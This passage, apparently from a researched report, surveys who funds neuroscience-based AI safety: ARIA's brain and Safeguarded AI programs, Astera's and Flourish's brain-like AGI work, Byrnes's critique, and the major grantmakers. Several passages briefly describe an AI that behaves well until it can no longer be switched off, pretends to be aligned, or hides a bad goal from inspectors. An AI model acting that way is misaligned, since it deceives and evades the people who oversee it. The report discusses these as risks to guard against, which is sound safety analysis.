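Carolan wants tools that can reach one type of cell in a circuit spread across several brain regions. ARIA's *Precision Neurotechnologies* describes three technical approaches. Some teams work from outside the brain with electric fields or sound. Others modify the brain, or add microscopic implants, so that it responds better to such fields. A third group wants to repair damaged pathways with engineered living cells. The program also pays for work with patients and clinicians on whether people would accept the results.

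Nir Grossman of Imperial College London leads one of the larger projects, worth £4.1 million according to Startups Magazine. His method, temporal interference, uses pairs of electric currents that alternate too fast for neurons to follow. Where two currents of slightly different frequencies cross, they produce a slow beat that neurons can follow. Currents at 2,000 and 2,010 cycles per second, for example, produce a beat of 10 cycles per second. By moving the crossing point, doctors could stimulate a region deep in the brain without an implant.

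Carolan's second program, Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies, was added in 2026 with a budget of £50 million. It addresses the problem that good treatments reach few people. Carolan's *Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies for Human Health* gives the example of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which US regulators approved more than 20 years ago. The number of procedures each year equals only 0.1 percent of the people who have the disease. Carolan blames much of this on the surgery. He wants a device that staff at an outpatient clinic could deliver in under 30 minutes, through blood vessels, nerves or the fluid around the brain. The device would also have to sense what the brain was doing and respond.

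ARIA's *Funded projects* lists ten teams, though ARIA had expected to choose about eight. Pietro Valdastri's team at the University of Leeds is building a soft robot that would carry a wireless implant through the fluid around the brain. Soyon Hong's team at University College London hopes to use modified immune cells to calm the circuits behind epileptic seizures. Ed Boyden, whose MIT laboratory produced the idea of the FRO, is developing contrast agents that would let ultrasound record neural activity.

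These are early feasibility studies, and none will treat patients. ARIA suggested budgets of £2 million to £4 million per team for the first three years. Some teams will then get two more years of funding, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants. In that second phase, Carolan aims for teams to reverse signs of disease in a large animal, such as a sheep or pig. Even if everything goes well, the program will probably end in about 2031 without testing a device in a person.

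ARIA also announced eight seed projects on the brain in November 2025, with a total cost of at most £4 million. One explores whether fungal networks could connect devices to the nervous system.

### Could the brain programs help AI safety anyway?

Carolan's theory of impact is about health. He expects easier procedures to allow earlier treatment, make treatment available to more people and generate data that reveal new targets for therapy. When he updated the brain space in August 2026, its purpose remained understanding and treating neurological and psychiatric disorders. In his thesis, "safety" means avoiding toxicity and tissue damage.

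The health purpose also affects who can get the money. Applicants to the second program had to name the condition they wanted to treat and explain how clinics could deliver the technology. A scientist who wanted to record moral judgments and use them to train an AI would have had trouble meeting those requirements.

Still, the expected data could be useful for the roadmap's fine-tuning proposal. Carolan argues that wider use of implants will produce real-world neural data that animal studies can't supply. But his teams will mostly target regions that doctors already stimulate for Parkinson's disease, epilepsy or depression, and recordings from those regions may reveal little about moral judgment.

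A fellowship project seems to be the closest ARIA comes to that proposal. Pillar VC, a US venture capital firm, lists Mariya Hendriksen's work under ARIA's brain space. According to Pillar VC's *Mariya Hendriksen*, she built software that uses an existing language model to turn brain recordings into words. She used 50 hours of recordings from a scanner that picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues instead proposes using recordings to change the language model. A project like Hendriksen's could still help them by showing how much information such recordings contain.

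### Meridial and Echo Labs

In April 2026, ARIA and Convergent Research launched Britain's first two Convergent FROs, which grew out of the training program that Convergent ran with ARIA. ARIA gave Meridial, the brain project, an initial £14 million, near the bottom of Convergent's usual range of $20 million to $50 million per FRO.

Meridial is building a microscopy platform to follow individual synapses in living animals over long periods. Most maps at this level of detail come from dead tissue, so they show the wiring at one moment. To learn how the wiring changes, scientists have to compare different animals and guess what happened in between. With Meridial's platform, they could look at the same connections before and after an animal learned something, fell ill or received a drug. Mehmet Fisek, Meridial's founder and chief executive, wants to follow synapses within a small region and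 along connections between distant regions.

If it works, the platform would address one of the main weaknesses of the plan to copy social instincts from a connectome. In the vole example, researchers could use repeated images to see which connections change when an animal bonds with a mate. The images would also help scientists study how brains learn, which matters for the roadmap's proposal to infer the brain's loss functions. To identify a loss function, though, scientists would also need to know what the neurons were doing and what signal caused the wiring to change.

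The stated purpose is again medical. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) describes a practical goal of helping researchers test drugs and improve treatment for disorders of the brain and spinal cord. In its announcement, Convergent Research mentioned development, disease, learning and treatment, but not AI safety.

ARIA gave Echo Labs an initial £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems, which has no connection with the brain. Kaja Wasik, Echo Labs' chief executive, says ecologists' observations are scattered and hard to combine. Her team plans to gather measurements on a large scale and train machine learning models to detect when an ecosystem is under stress, so that governments and businesses can act before it collapses.

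### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's AI safety program relies on mathematical proof. Suppose a company wants an AI system to help run a power grid. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on how much the AI may increase the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI would design a controller and produce a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the certificate, and the company would use the controller only if it passed.

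This works because checking a certificate can be far easier than finding one. AI can do the search without anyone having to trust it. But people still have to trust the model of the grid and the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann acknowledges that people will need to examine these parts most carefully.

David Dalrymple started the program in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under such guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. He changed the plan because AI progressed faster than he had expected.

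In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes how quickly he changed the program. ARIA was about to choose a team to train specialized AI for it. He thought new commercial models would soon have most of the necessary abilities, and told a colleague that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed during a call. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the mathematical tools.

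Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a firewall mathematically proven to be secure, which could protect power grids and water systems from attackers who use AI.

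This has a good precedent. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, once ran a DARPA program on formally verified software. In a 2017 demonstration, the program's software stopped hackers who attacked an unmanned helicopter in flight. But a secure firewall would protect people from what an AI system might do, or what someone might do with it, without making the AI itself safer. So ARIA's program has moved further from the problem that Mineault and colleagues want neuroscience to solve.

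Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. By May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but still had some for applications. ARIA offers the program's funding on a rolling basis, according to its *Trust Everything, Everywhere*. ARIA also helps pay for the Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

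### Does ARIA connect the two?

The argument that brain research can make AI safer comes from people outside ARIA, such as Mineault, Payne and Marblestone. Carolan's published reasons for his programs concern patients, and Ammann's thesis is about mathematics and software. She also proposes drawing on economics and psychology to study how people should agree on a specification, but she doesn't mention neuroscience there.

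The two approaches also differ on what makes AI safe. Safeguarded AI relies on proofs, and a valid proof holds even if a hostile system found it, so the AI's motives matter much less. Payne and Marblestone want to change those motives. Their approach would be most useful where nobody can write a good specification. Engineers can define a blackout in a formula, for example, but would struggle to define kindness that way. A funder could therefore consistently support both approaches.

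However, Dalrymple's reasons for changing his plan suggest that ARIA's AI safety staff would hesitate to fund brain mapping and long recording programs. He came to expect AI to change society sooner than he had once thought, so he moved toward software, where people find out quickly whether something works. Brain mapping and long recording programs would take longer to show whether they work.

ARIA also has a few weaker ties to neuroscience-based AI safety. Ammann previously founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists to study intelligent behavior. The Sociable reported that the ideas in ARIA's new trust space include "verifiable neuro-privacy", with secure communication between brains as one example. That would protect people's brain data, which is a different problem from making AI safe.

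ARIA connects biology with AI more openly in its computing work, which aims mainly at efficiency. In its Nature-Inspired Computation space, it looks to living things for ways to build systems that adapt better and need less data and energy. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA also awarded nearly £9 million to Rain Neuromorphics, an American company backed by Sam Altman, to develop energy-efficient AI. They couldn't establish whether the company was still trading. Greater efficiency makes AI cheaper to run and may make it more capable, but neither change makes it safer.

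Safeguarded AI counts as direct funding for AI safety, but it doesn't use neuroscience. The two brain programs, the seed grants and Meridial are enabling funding. ARIA therefore appears to provide no direct funding for neuroscience-based AI safety research. Its enabling funding totals between £119 million and £137 million, depending on whether Meridial and the seed grants have separate budgets.

This could change faster at ARIA than at NIH, since one director and two executives were enough to redirect £18 million. But a director would need to show how the work benefits Britain, as the ARIA Act requires. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, has questioned whether ARIA's awards to American companies meet that requirement. ARIA replied that more than 80 percent of its funding goes to teams in the UK, and that its contracts with foreign organizations bring benefits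 back to the country. A director could more easily show a benefit to Britain from a Parkinson's treatment that British hospitals could use than from a theory of social instincts that American AI companies might adopt.

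## Why are Astera and Flourish paying for brain-like AI, and could that add to the risk?

The Astera Institute, a California nonprofit, wants to find out how the brain produces intelligence and then build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the same principles. AGI is AI that can perform tasks as well as people can. Jed McCaleb, who co-founded and funds Astera, gives safety as one of his reasons. Flourish, a company that has raised $500 million for related science, promises AI that uses less energy and keeps learning.

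Astera and Flourish want to build brain-like AI themselves, whereas ARIA and the BRAIN Initiative pay for tools and data that AI developers might use one day. Critics worry that research like Astera's and Flourish's will make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to make it safe.

### McCaleb's commitments

McCaleb made his money by founding the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar. He started Astera in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou, and it has had an AGI program, Obelisk, from the beginning.

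The effort grew quickly in the winter of 2025–26. In December, Astera hired the neuroscientist Doris Tsao and promised her program more than $600 million over ten years (Astera, 2025). In February, it narrowed its focus to intelligence and AI-enabled life sciences, and reorganized its technical divisions to run semi-independently, like startups (McCaleb and Chou, 2026). Two days later, McCaleb announced that Dileep George was joining from Google DeepMind to lead Astera's neuro-inspired AGI effort, and committed over $1 billion for the coming decade (McCaleb, 2026). George had earlier co-founded Vicarious, an AI company whose software learned to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, from about as few examples as a person would need.

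McCaleb's $1 billion may already include Tsao's $600 million, since his announcement discusses both programs. But according to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes profile, the $600 million is additional. The total is therefore just over $1 billion or just over $1.6 billion, all of it committed rather than spent. Even the lower figure averages $100 million a year, more than three times Amaranth's entire grant to Enigma. The higher figure would equal about two fifths of McCaleb's cryptocurrency fortune, which Forbes puts at $3.9 billion.

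McCaleb wants AGI that is "safe, efficient and aligned", so this is direct funding, though the share that will go to safety research doesn't appear to be public.

### Reading the brain and writing to it

Tsao is known for working out how neurons represent faces and objects. She now suspects that the brain represents the world by combining elementary parts according to rules, much as a language combines words according to grammar. Her team plans to test this by recording from many neurons while animals see and do a wide range of things, then writing patterns of activity back into the brain to change what the animals perceive.

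Suppose the researchers have recorded a monkey's neurons while it looked at red cubes, red balls and green cubes. If Tsao is right, they should be able to work out the pattern for a green ball, which this monkey has never seen, and write it into the monkey's brain. If the monkey then behaves as though a green ball were in front of it, they have understood that part of the code. This would be much stronger evidence of understanding than a model that only predicts neural activity.

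In March 2026 the team was still planning to fit mice with tiny brain interfaces and record from them in mazes. According to the Forbes profile on QOSHE, it intends to move on to monkeys and people, and its researchers talk about putting the image of an apple into someone's mind. Tsao needs the interface as a scientific instrument, whereas Merge Labs is developing one as a product.

Her program has since stated its aim more boldly. On its *Neuro* web page, Astera writes of "engineering consciousness" and hopes to learn how to tell whether an AI has any experience at all. Knowing this would matter a great deal for how people should treat AI, but it wouldn't show whether the AI was safe.

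George's division works on the AI systems. He hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. The division studies how a system can keep learning from experience, plan several levels ahead, and work out which of its actions led to a reward much later. George's team is supposed to draw designs from Tsao's findings, and its attempts to build them should raise new questions for Tsao.

### Why a brain-like AI might be safer

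On safety, McCaleb expects a system that works more like a brain to be easier to understand and to think more like us. By contrast, he considers today's leading models, which use a design called the transformer, opaque and possibly "very alien".

Tsao's experiments give some support to the claim about understanding. If her team can write the pattern for a green ball into a monkey's brain, they know what that pattern represents, and they could interpret part of an AI that used the same code. But George's team plans to borrow principles from the brain, and an AI built on those principles would still learn its own connections from experience, so an engineer could know how it learns without knowing what it has learned.

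Astera also wants its AI to keep learning after release, so an engineer who inspects such a system may have to inspect it again within days. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Steven Byrnes lists continual learning among the unsolved obstacles to relying on interpretability alone.

McCaleb writes that brain-like systems could be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", but the safety problem he describes a few lines earlier concerns goals. A con artist sees the world much as his victims do and understands them well enough to rob them, yet his goals conflict with theirs. McCaleb's argument therefore also has to assume either that good goals come with the brain's way of thinking, or that his researchers will find out where good goals come from and build them in too.

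Astera's research plans lean more toward thinking than motivation. One of Tsao's research questions is how the self acquires motivations, but most of her program concerns objects, concepts and the wiring that supports them. Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the AI division's web page as of July 2026, lists six research problems, including planning, reasoning and learning from little data. None is about giving an AI good goals, and the word "safe" doesn't appear on the page. An apparently older version with the same title opened with the obstacles to "safe and successful AGI". The current page suggests that the division treats safety as something that will follow from the design, though a web page is weak evidence of priorities, and McCaleb was still making the safety argument to Forbes in March.

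### Byrnes and the empty slot

Astera also supports Byrnes, who thinks this is wrong. He has studied the safety of brain-like AGI since 2019, and his distinction between the brain's learning and steering subsystems underlies Payne and Marblestone's essay. *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* lists a grant that paid for his research from March 2021 to August 2022. At the end of *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), he thanks McCaleb and Astera for their support since then. He still called himself a research fellow at Astera in a profile from September 2026, so he seems to have kept his position through the reorganization. The amount of his funding doesn't appear to be public, but one researcher can account for only a tiny part of $100 million a year.

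Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes mostly from one powerful learning algorithm centered on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that somebody will eventually work it out or reinvent it. Those developers will need to give their AI a reward function and won't know what to write. While the AI is weak, they can try one, switch the AI off when it misbehaves, and try another. This stops working at some level of ability, because a capable AI with bad goals might behave well until it is too late to switch it off. Byrnes wants a literature of workable reward functions to be available when those developers need it.

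Byrnes has two rough plans, and he doesn't trust either. In the first, developers would plant good desires in an AI at some point in its training and hope they last. He worries that they won't, because the AI will keep learning, form new concepts and discover options nobody had in mind when they planted the desires. In the second, developers would base the reward function on human social instincts such as compassion and the wish to follow norms. At least some people with these instincts turn out wise and kind, which suggests it can be done. His main concern with this plan is that the instincts may produce good behavior only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others strong enough to restrain it.

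By the end of 2024 Byrnes had published a sketch of how social instincts might work in the brain, including a proposed circuit that makes us feel good or bad about what happens to other people, depending on whether we like them. He spent 2025 trying to turn that neuroscience into a plan for AI, which he compares to wading through waist-deep mud. For 2026 he planned to work out what an AGI with such instincts would do, and in July he published long notes on the question. So far he has produced concepts and hypotheses. He hopes to write reward functions as pseudocode and find ways to test parts of them in advance, but brain-like AGI doesn't exist yet, so there is very little to experiment on.

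Byrnes disagrees directly with Astera's AGI program. In July 2024, before George joined Astera, Byrnes published an open response to him. Both think that transformers probably won't lead to AGI and that the cortex's learning algorithm might. But Byrnes argued that understanding the cortex would do almost nothing to solve the problem of motivation, because the brain computes its basic drives elsewhere, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He urged George to work on motivation before finishing the learning algorithm.

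Byrnes doubts that good goals appear by themselves, because a game-playing program whose reward is always zero will keep making random moves and won't start helping the other characters. Similarly, high-functioning sociopaths can be very capable without caring about anyone.

According to Byrnes, George expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt. That has worked for plenty of technologies. Byrnes replied that many obvious and severe problems go unsolved for decades, and that companies could make a lot of money from an AI that secretly didn't care about people, as long as it was too weak to act on that indifference. McCaleb deserves some credit for paying both men. It would be more reassuring if George's division had to answer Byrnes's objections before reaching an agreed level of capability, but Astera hasn't announced such a rule.

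### Flourish

Flourish is pursuing the same science as a business. It has raised $500 million, about half of what McCaleb has committed to AGI over ten years, and presumably raised it on a shorter schedule. Its pitch is that brains use very little energy and keep learning throughout life, while current AI does neither. Astera makes both arguments too, noting that a brain needs only about 20 watts.

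Neither argument is about safety. Flourish might have safety plans that it doesn't use to attract investors, but judging by its pitch, the money is an investment in more capable AI. The money could count as enabling funding if safety researchers were able to use the results.

Low power use and continual learning could both make safety harder. An AI that needs little power is cheap to copy, and a government that watched for dangerous AI by monitoring large data centers might miss it. Continual learning is why Byrnes worries about planted desires. Customers would still value both features, and Flourish, like Metamorphic, will be under pressure to sell what it builds. Byrnes doubts that profit will push companies toward the most important alignment research soon enough, because an AI with bad goals can be useful while people can still control it.

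George told Forbes that startups have to worry about the next demonstration and the fundraising that depends on it. As a nonprofit, Astera has more freedom to wait. It could use that freedom to delay risky work, but George values it mainly because it lets his researchers concentrate on hard problems.

### Bostrom's warning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw a danger in this kind of research in 2014. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he discussed whole brain emulation, scanning a particular person's brain and running a copy of it on a computer. A faithful copy would keep that person's beliefs, desires and personality, but Bostrom expected cruder methods to produce a distorted, roughly human mind first. He thought that even before then, the effort would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI that borrows the brain's methods without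 copying anyone's brain.

Daniel Eth wrote in 2017 that Bostrom considered brain-inspired AGI less safe than either emulation or AGI designed from the ground up. Brain-inspired AGI would be messier than a system designed from scratch, and so harder to align. It would also lack the main attraction of an emulation, which is that it could be a copy of someone we already had reason to trust.

Bostrom didn't reject brain emulation altogether. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, lists conditions under which promoting it looks better, including doubting that people will solve the problem of controlling AI in any other way and not being very worried about brain-inspired AI. A funder who was worried about brain-inspired AI would need a large benefit from emulation to make up for the risk. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026)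 calls the safety case for emulation weak, partly because an emulated person isn't obviously more trustworthy than an AI.

Bostrom worried that brain-inspired AI could emerge as a by-product of a project with another goal. Astera and Flourish are trying to build it, so his worry can apply to them without any leak or spillover.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) extends the argument. On the way to a complete emulation, scientists will learn to build what the author calls partial brain emulations, which imitate parts of the brain or some of the methods that make it powerful. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron and a working version of one of the brain's learning rules would both count. Unless the project hasn't got very far, these parts will be powerful, and AI developers will combine them with whatever they already have. On this view, solving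 anything between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be bad, even though solving nearly all of it would be wonderful.

Using machine learning to fill gaps in our understanding of the brain increases the risk. Suppose a team understands how cortical neurons respond over half a minute but not how they change over a day. It could train an artificial learning rule to stand in for the slower changes. The resulting system might act like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually stop doing so, because a useful rule is much easier to find than the one human brains use. The team would then have a capable system but no longer have good reason to expect it to have human values.

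This author admits to being no expert in neuroscience and to having formed these opinions recently. The argument also depends on brains containing methods that today's AI lacks and developers would want. The author thinks the danger comes from projects that aim for the algorithms behind intelligence, and names Flourish as a group that might find them. The author considers ordinary brain research fairly unlikely to produce anything dangerous soon.

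### Should Astera publish everything?

McCaleb thinks that spreading work across the field serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away". Tsao's program promises to share its results, data, code and methods as they come, and says it would be delighted if others built on its ideas. It also plans to publish only outside traditional journals, which should speed up sharing.

There is a strong case for publishing results that help safety. Byrnes's reward functions could go unused if Astera kept them private, because the person who needs them may work elsewhere. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes and keeps one rich donor from being the only person who knows how to build AGI.

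Publishing a brain-like learning algorithm could add to the risk. Astera will have a few dozen AI researchers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train its latest model. If George's team discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples and published it, companies with that much equipment could probably do more with it than he could, and they wouldn't have to use any safety features he had designed around it.

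Secrecy has problems too. The critic who made the case against emulation doubts that a large project could keep its results from leaking for as long as the work would take. Secrecy would also make it harder for Astera to hire, because openness is one of the few attractions it can offer researchers who could earn far more at OpenAI. A compromise would be to publish brain data and research on motivation freely, but have someone outside the AI division review new learning algorithms before release. Astera's stated policy is to do everything in the open.

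### Which knowledge would come first?

Byrnes accepts much of the objection but makes an exception for brain maps. In a 2023 essay he argued that they would reveal the brain's drives sooner than its learning algorithm. A wiring map of an adult cortex mostly records what that animal has learned. Looking for the learning algorithm there would be like studying a trained AI model's billions of numbers to work out how engineers trained it. The hypothalamus and brainstem, in his view, contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits that are mostly fixed from birth, so a map of their wiring would show much more about what they do. Payne and Marblestone's proposal for IFP targets the same circuits.

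A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, apparently Byrnes, would guess that an unspecified emulation project was harmful, but counts certain brain-mapping projects among the work he is most enthusiastic about. The post had already said that mapping might be an exception.

This is a good defense of E11 and of the part of the BRAIN Initiative that maps whole mouse brains, but a weak defense of Astera. Tsao plans to record how the brain represents objects and thoughts, and George has spent his career on how the cortex learns and reasons. Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives before the cortex, ideally long before. He complained in 2023 that nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms worked on the learning parts of the brain, which were probably easier to understand. McCaleb's funding adds to that imbalance unless he spends much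 more on motivation than his announcements suggest.

Mineault and colleagues rely on a broader form of the same idea. In their summary of the roadmap, they accept that some ways of studying the brain could increase the risk from AI. They propose choosing work that might improve safety without making AI dramatically more capable, so that safety advances faster than capability. People in the field call this differential progress.

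The standard is sensible, but Astera's program doesn't clearly meet it. When Mineault and colleagues describe the older kind of NeuroAI, which aimed at capability, they mention reasoning, agency and representations built from reusable parts. George is working on reasoning and planning, and Tsao's central hypothesis is that the brain builds its representations from reusable parts. Astera could reply that capability and safety are hard to separate in an AI designed to be understandable. That may be true, but then the case for the program depends entirely on whether the AI turns out to be understandable and well motivated.

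### Betting against transformers

McCaleb's stated reason is that the field has bet too heavily on one design. Companies earn money by making transformers larger, so they leave most alternatives unexplored. If every leading AI is a transformer and nobody learns to understand or align transformers, people will have no other design to use. It makes sense for a philanthropist to pay for alternatives, because a company would struggle to justify ten years of research before its first product.

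But the argument depends on a forecast, and different forecasts lead to very different conclusions:

| Forecast | What Astera's program would do |
|---|---|
| Transformers never lead to AGI | It brings AGI forward by finding the missing parts, so its safety depends on solving motivation first |
| Transformers lead to AGI within a few years | It probably arrives too late to add much danger, or to offer a safer design |
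| Transformers lead to AGI slowly | It might offer a safer design in time, or give companies parts that make transformers more powerful |

McCaleb and George doubt that larger transformers will produce AGI. If they are right, no one can build dangerous AGI until someone discovers what is missing, and Astera is paying to discover it sooner. Their research therefore looks most valuable if transformers fall short, but that is also when the objection that it adds to the risk is strongest. Byrnes shares their doubt about transformers, and for him it is a reason to hope that understanding the cortex takes longer.

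Recent evidence weakens that doubt but doesn't settle the matter. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to judge for themselves, Axios reported. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Sam Altman had told Forbes in January that AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs, which suggests steady improvement of the current approach, possibly with ideas borrowed from elsewhere. In February, McCaleb published his list of what AI still couldn't do, including planning over long periods, and stronger models have appeared since.

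Byrnes conceded in December 2025 that language models had not yet reached the plateau he expects, but in July 2026 he still argued that they owe most of their ability to imitating people. He also sets a higher bar for AGI than Brockman seems to, something closer to a new species that could run the world without us. A model can do a lot of useful work and still fall short of that, so better test scores alone won't resolve the dispute. It would help to see whether transformers can run a company for years without supervision, or keep mastering new fields without retraining.

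The third forecast seems the hardest to act on. A safer design helps only if companies adopt it, and to do so they would have to give up a technology they know and have spent heavily on. Adding one useful mechanism from the brain to a transformer would be much easier. Companies would probably adopt a better learning rule at once, but they would adopt a reward function modeled on compassion only if it was shown to improve the product or a regulator required it.

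### Would brain research change AI at all?

McCaleb's hopes and his critics' fears both depend on discoveries about the brain changing how people build AI. The evidence for this is mixed. In the roadmap's toy simulation, the brain-inspired method added very little to ordinary adversarial training. That experiment tested only resistance to attack, but if its result is typical, Astera's work may be harmless and of little use for safety.

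On the other hand, people do carry brain research into companies, as some of Enigma's team did when they founded Metamorphic. Open neuroscience can therefore reach a commercial AI laboratory without theft or leaks, though this doesn't show that brain-like models work better than ordinary ones.

George's team plans to measure its progress on tasks where people currently do much better than AI. If its systems start to win on those tasks, the critics will have been right that the brain contains useful methods that transformers lack. McCaleb's researchers could test his safety claim separately by building a brain-like system and a transformer of similar ability, hiding the same bad goal in each, and comparing how often outside inspectors find it. Astera doesn't appear to have announced such an experiment. Astera could also reduce the risk by paying for more work on motivation. One percent of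 the $1 billion would provide $1 million a year for ten years, enough to give Byrnes a small team.

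## Do the main AI safety funders support neuroscience?

Most large grantmakers for technical AI safety neither ask for neuroscience nor exclude it. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences don't list it among their topics, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) invites cognitive scientists to apply. The Foresight Institute, a much smaller funder, has offered AI safety grants for neurotechnology since 2023, though in 2026 it moved brain research into a program for science.

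### What the large funders invite

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months in 2025. Its guide for applicants (Open Philanthropy, 2025) describes 21 research areas, most of them about large language models: why they misbehave, how to detect it, and what happens inside them. None is about the brain. The closest in name is "LLM psychology", which studies how a model behaves when it has several options. It excludes research on how models learn skills, understand language or process images, the topics on which scientists most often compare models with brains.

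Of the ideas in the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, a method for interpreting AI models would have had the best chance of funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in using a model's internal workings for a practical purpose, such as steering its behavior, provided that the applicant compared the method with simpler ones like rewriting the prompt. A method from neuroscience could qualify on the same terms as any other.

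Open Philanthropy would have held a brain-inspired architecture to what it calls a "high bar". The applicant would eventually have had to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small one, and check whether it was easier to interpret. A plan to copy the brain's social drives would probably have counted as a "moonshot" and faced an equally high bar. The applicant would have needed a strong research record and an explanation of how the plan would deal with threats such as an AI that only pretends to be aligned. Open Philanthropy did offer three- or six-month planning grants for moonshots, which would have suited an idea this undeveloped.

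Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offers grants of up to $5 million for research on trustworthy AI. Its *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) says that progress will probably require insights from other fields. It draws parallels with control theory, economics and contract law, but not neuroscience.

Schmidt Sciences also welcomes proposals that don't match its questions exactly. One of its questions is which training methods change what a model has learned to aim for, rather than its surface behavior. This suits the roadmap well, since Mineault and colleagues hope that fine-tuning on brain data will do something similar. Projects purely about interpretability have to apply to a separate Schmidt program. The Schmidts are also among E11's donors, so they fund both brain mapping and AI safety, but the agenda doesn't connect the two.

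The AI Safety Fund has had over $10 million since late 2023 from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that received more than $5 million in total. They deal mostly with biological threats, cybersecurity and the behavior of AI agents, and none has neuroscience in its title. But the fund had asked for proposals on those subjects, so the list doesn't show how it would have judged a neuroscientist's application. The fund plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Mapping a brain would be too broad, but a small experiment on an existing model might fit.

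The Long-Term Future Fund often supports individuals. Its *November 2020* (2020) list of grants includes up to $40,000 for a PhD student in technical AI safety. Grants of that size would suit a theorist like Byrnes better than a laboratory that has to buy microscopes. The list is too old to show the fund's current size or interests.

AISI's Alignment Project is the most open of these programs to research on the mind. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government's *The Alignment Project* lists typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million per project and invites researchers "from computer sciences to cognitive science".

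Cognitive science studies how people think, often without studying the brain. For example, a study of when people fall for an AI's misleading argument could help safety without any knowledge of neurons. The roadmap's proposal for cognitive architectures would fit the invitation better than its plans for brain recordings. It is unclear whether any of the 60 projects uses brain data. By August 2026, UK AISI had closed applications and said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

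### Open Philanthropy's grant to Convergent

Open Philanthropy has funded Convergent Research, an organization that supports brain mapping, but not for AI safety. In May 2025 it recommended $1.1 million over two years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of its grants. The money came from Open Philanthropy's Abundance and Growth Fund rather than its AI program, and the stated reason was that focused research organizations speed up scientific and technological progress.

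The grant shows that Open Philanthropy likes Convergent's way of organizing science. It doesn't show what Open Philanthropy's AI staff think of brain mapping, because they may never have considered a proposal for it. The grant is for general support, so Convergent could spend some of it on helping E11 or all of it on projects outside neuroscience. Its stated purpose makes it enabling funding at most, and it is less than a third of one percent of the money Convergent says it has secured.

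Open Philanthropy made an earlier gift to Ed Boyden's neurobiology group at MIT as support for basic science. It said it had only a "somewhat limited sense" of how neuroscience compared with the other basic sciences it could fund.

### What Foresight has funded

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that began in 1986 with an interest in nanotechnology. In August 2023 it launched a grant program for approaches to AI safety that it considered underexplored. The money available has since risen and fallen, and the place of brain research has changed:

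| Date | Annual budget | Place of brain research |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | One of three AI safety areas |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | One of four AI safety areas |
| June 2026 | About $3 million | One of seven areas, which also included longevity and nanotechnology |
| Call closing October 31, 2026 | No total given | Whole brain emulation, listed under science |

The often-quoted $5 million a year therefore covers all four areas in 2025. Foresight doesn't appear to publish neurotechnology's share or the size of each grant. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) gives a range of $10,000 to over $300,000 for single grants in 2025. An equal split would have given neurotechnology between $1.1 million and $1.4 million a year, and at that rate Foresight would need more than 20 years to match Amaranth's grant to Enigma.

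*Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* gives Foresight Institute's first argument for neurotechnology. Foresight hoped to speed up whole brain emulation enough for aligned software minds to exist before unaligned AGI. It expects emulations to be easier to interpret and align because they would think like people.

Foresight Institute describes several grants for neuroscience-based AI safety research. One was seed money for measuring how every neuron of the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs. Another went to a researcher who wants to simulate how a brain grows from a single cell. A third supports an x-ray method that might make mapping a human brain practical, and so help scientists understand empathy and motivation.

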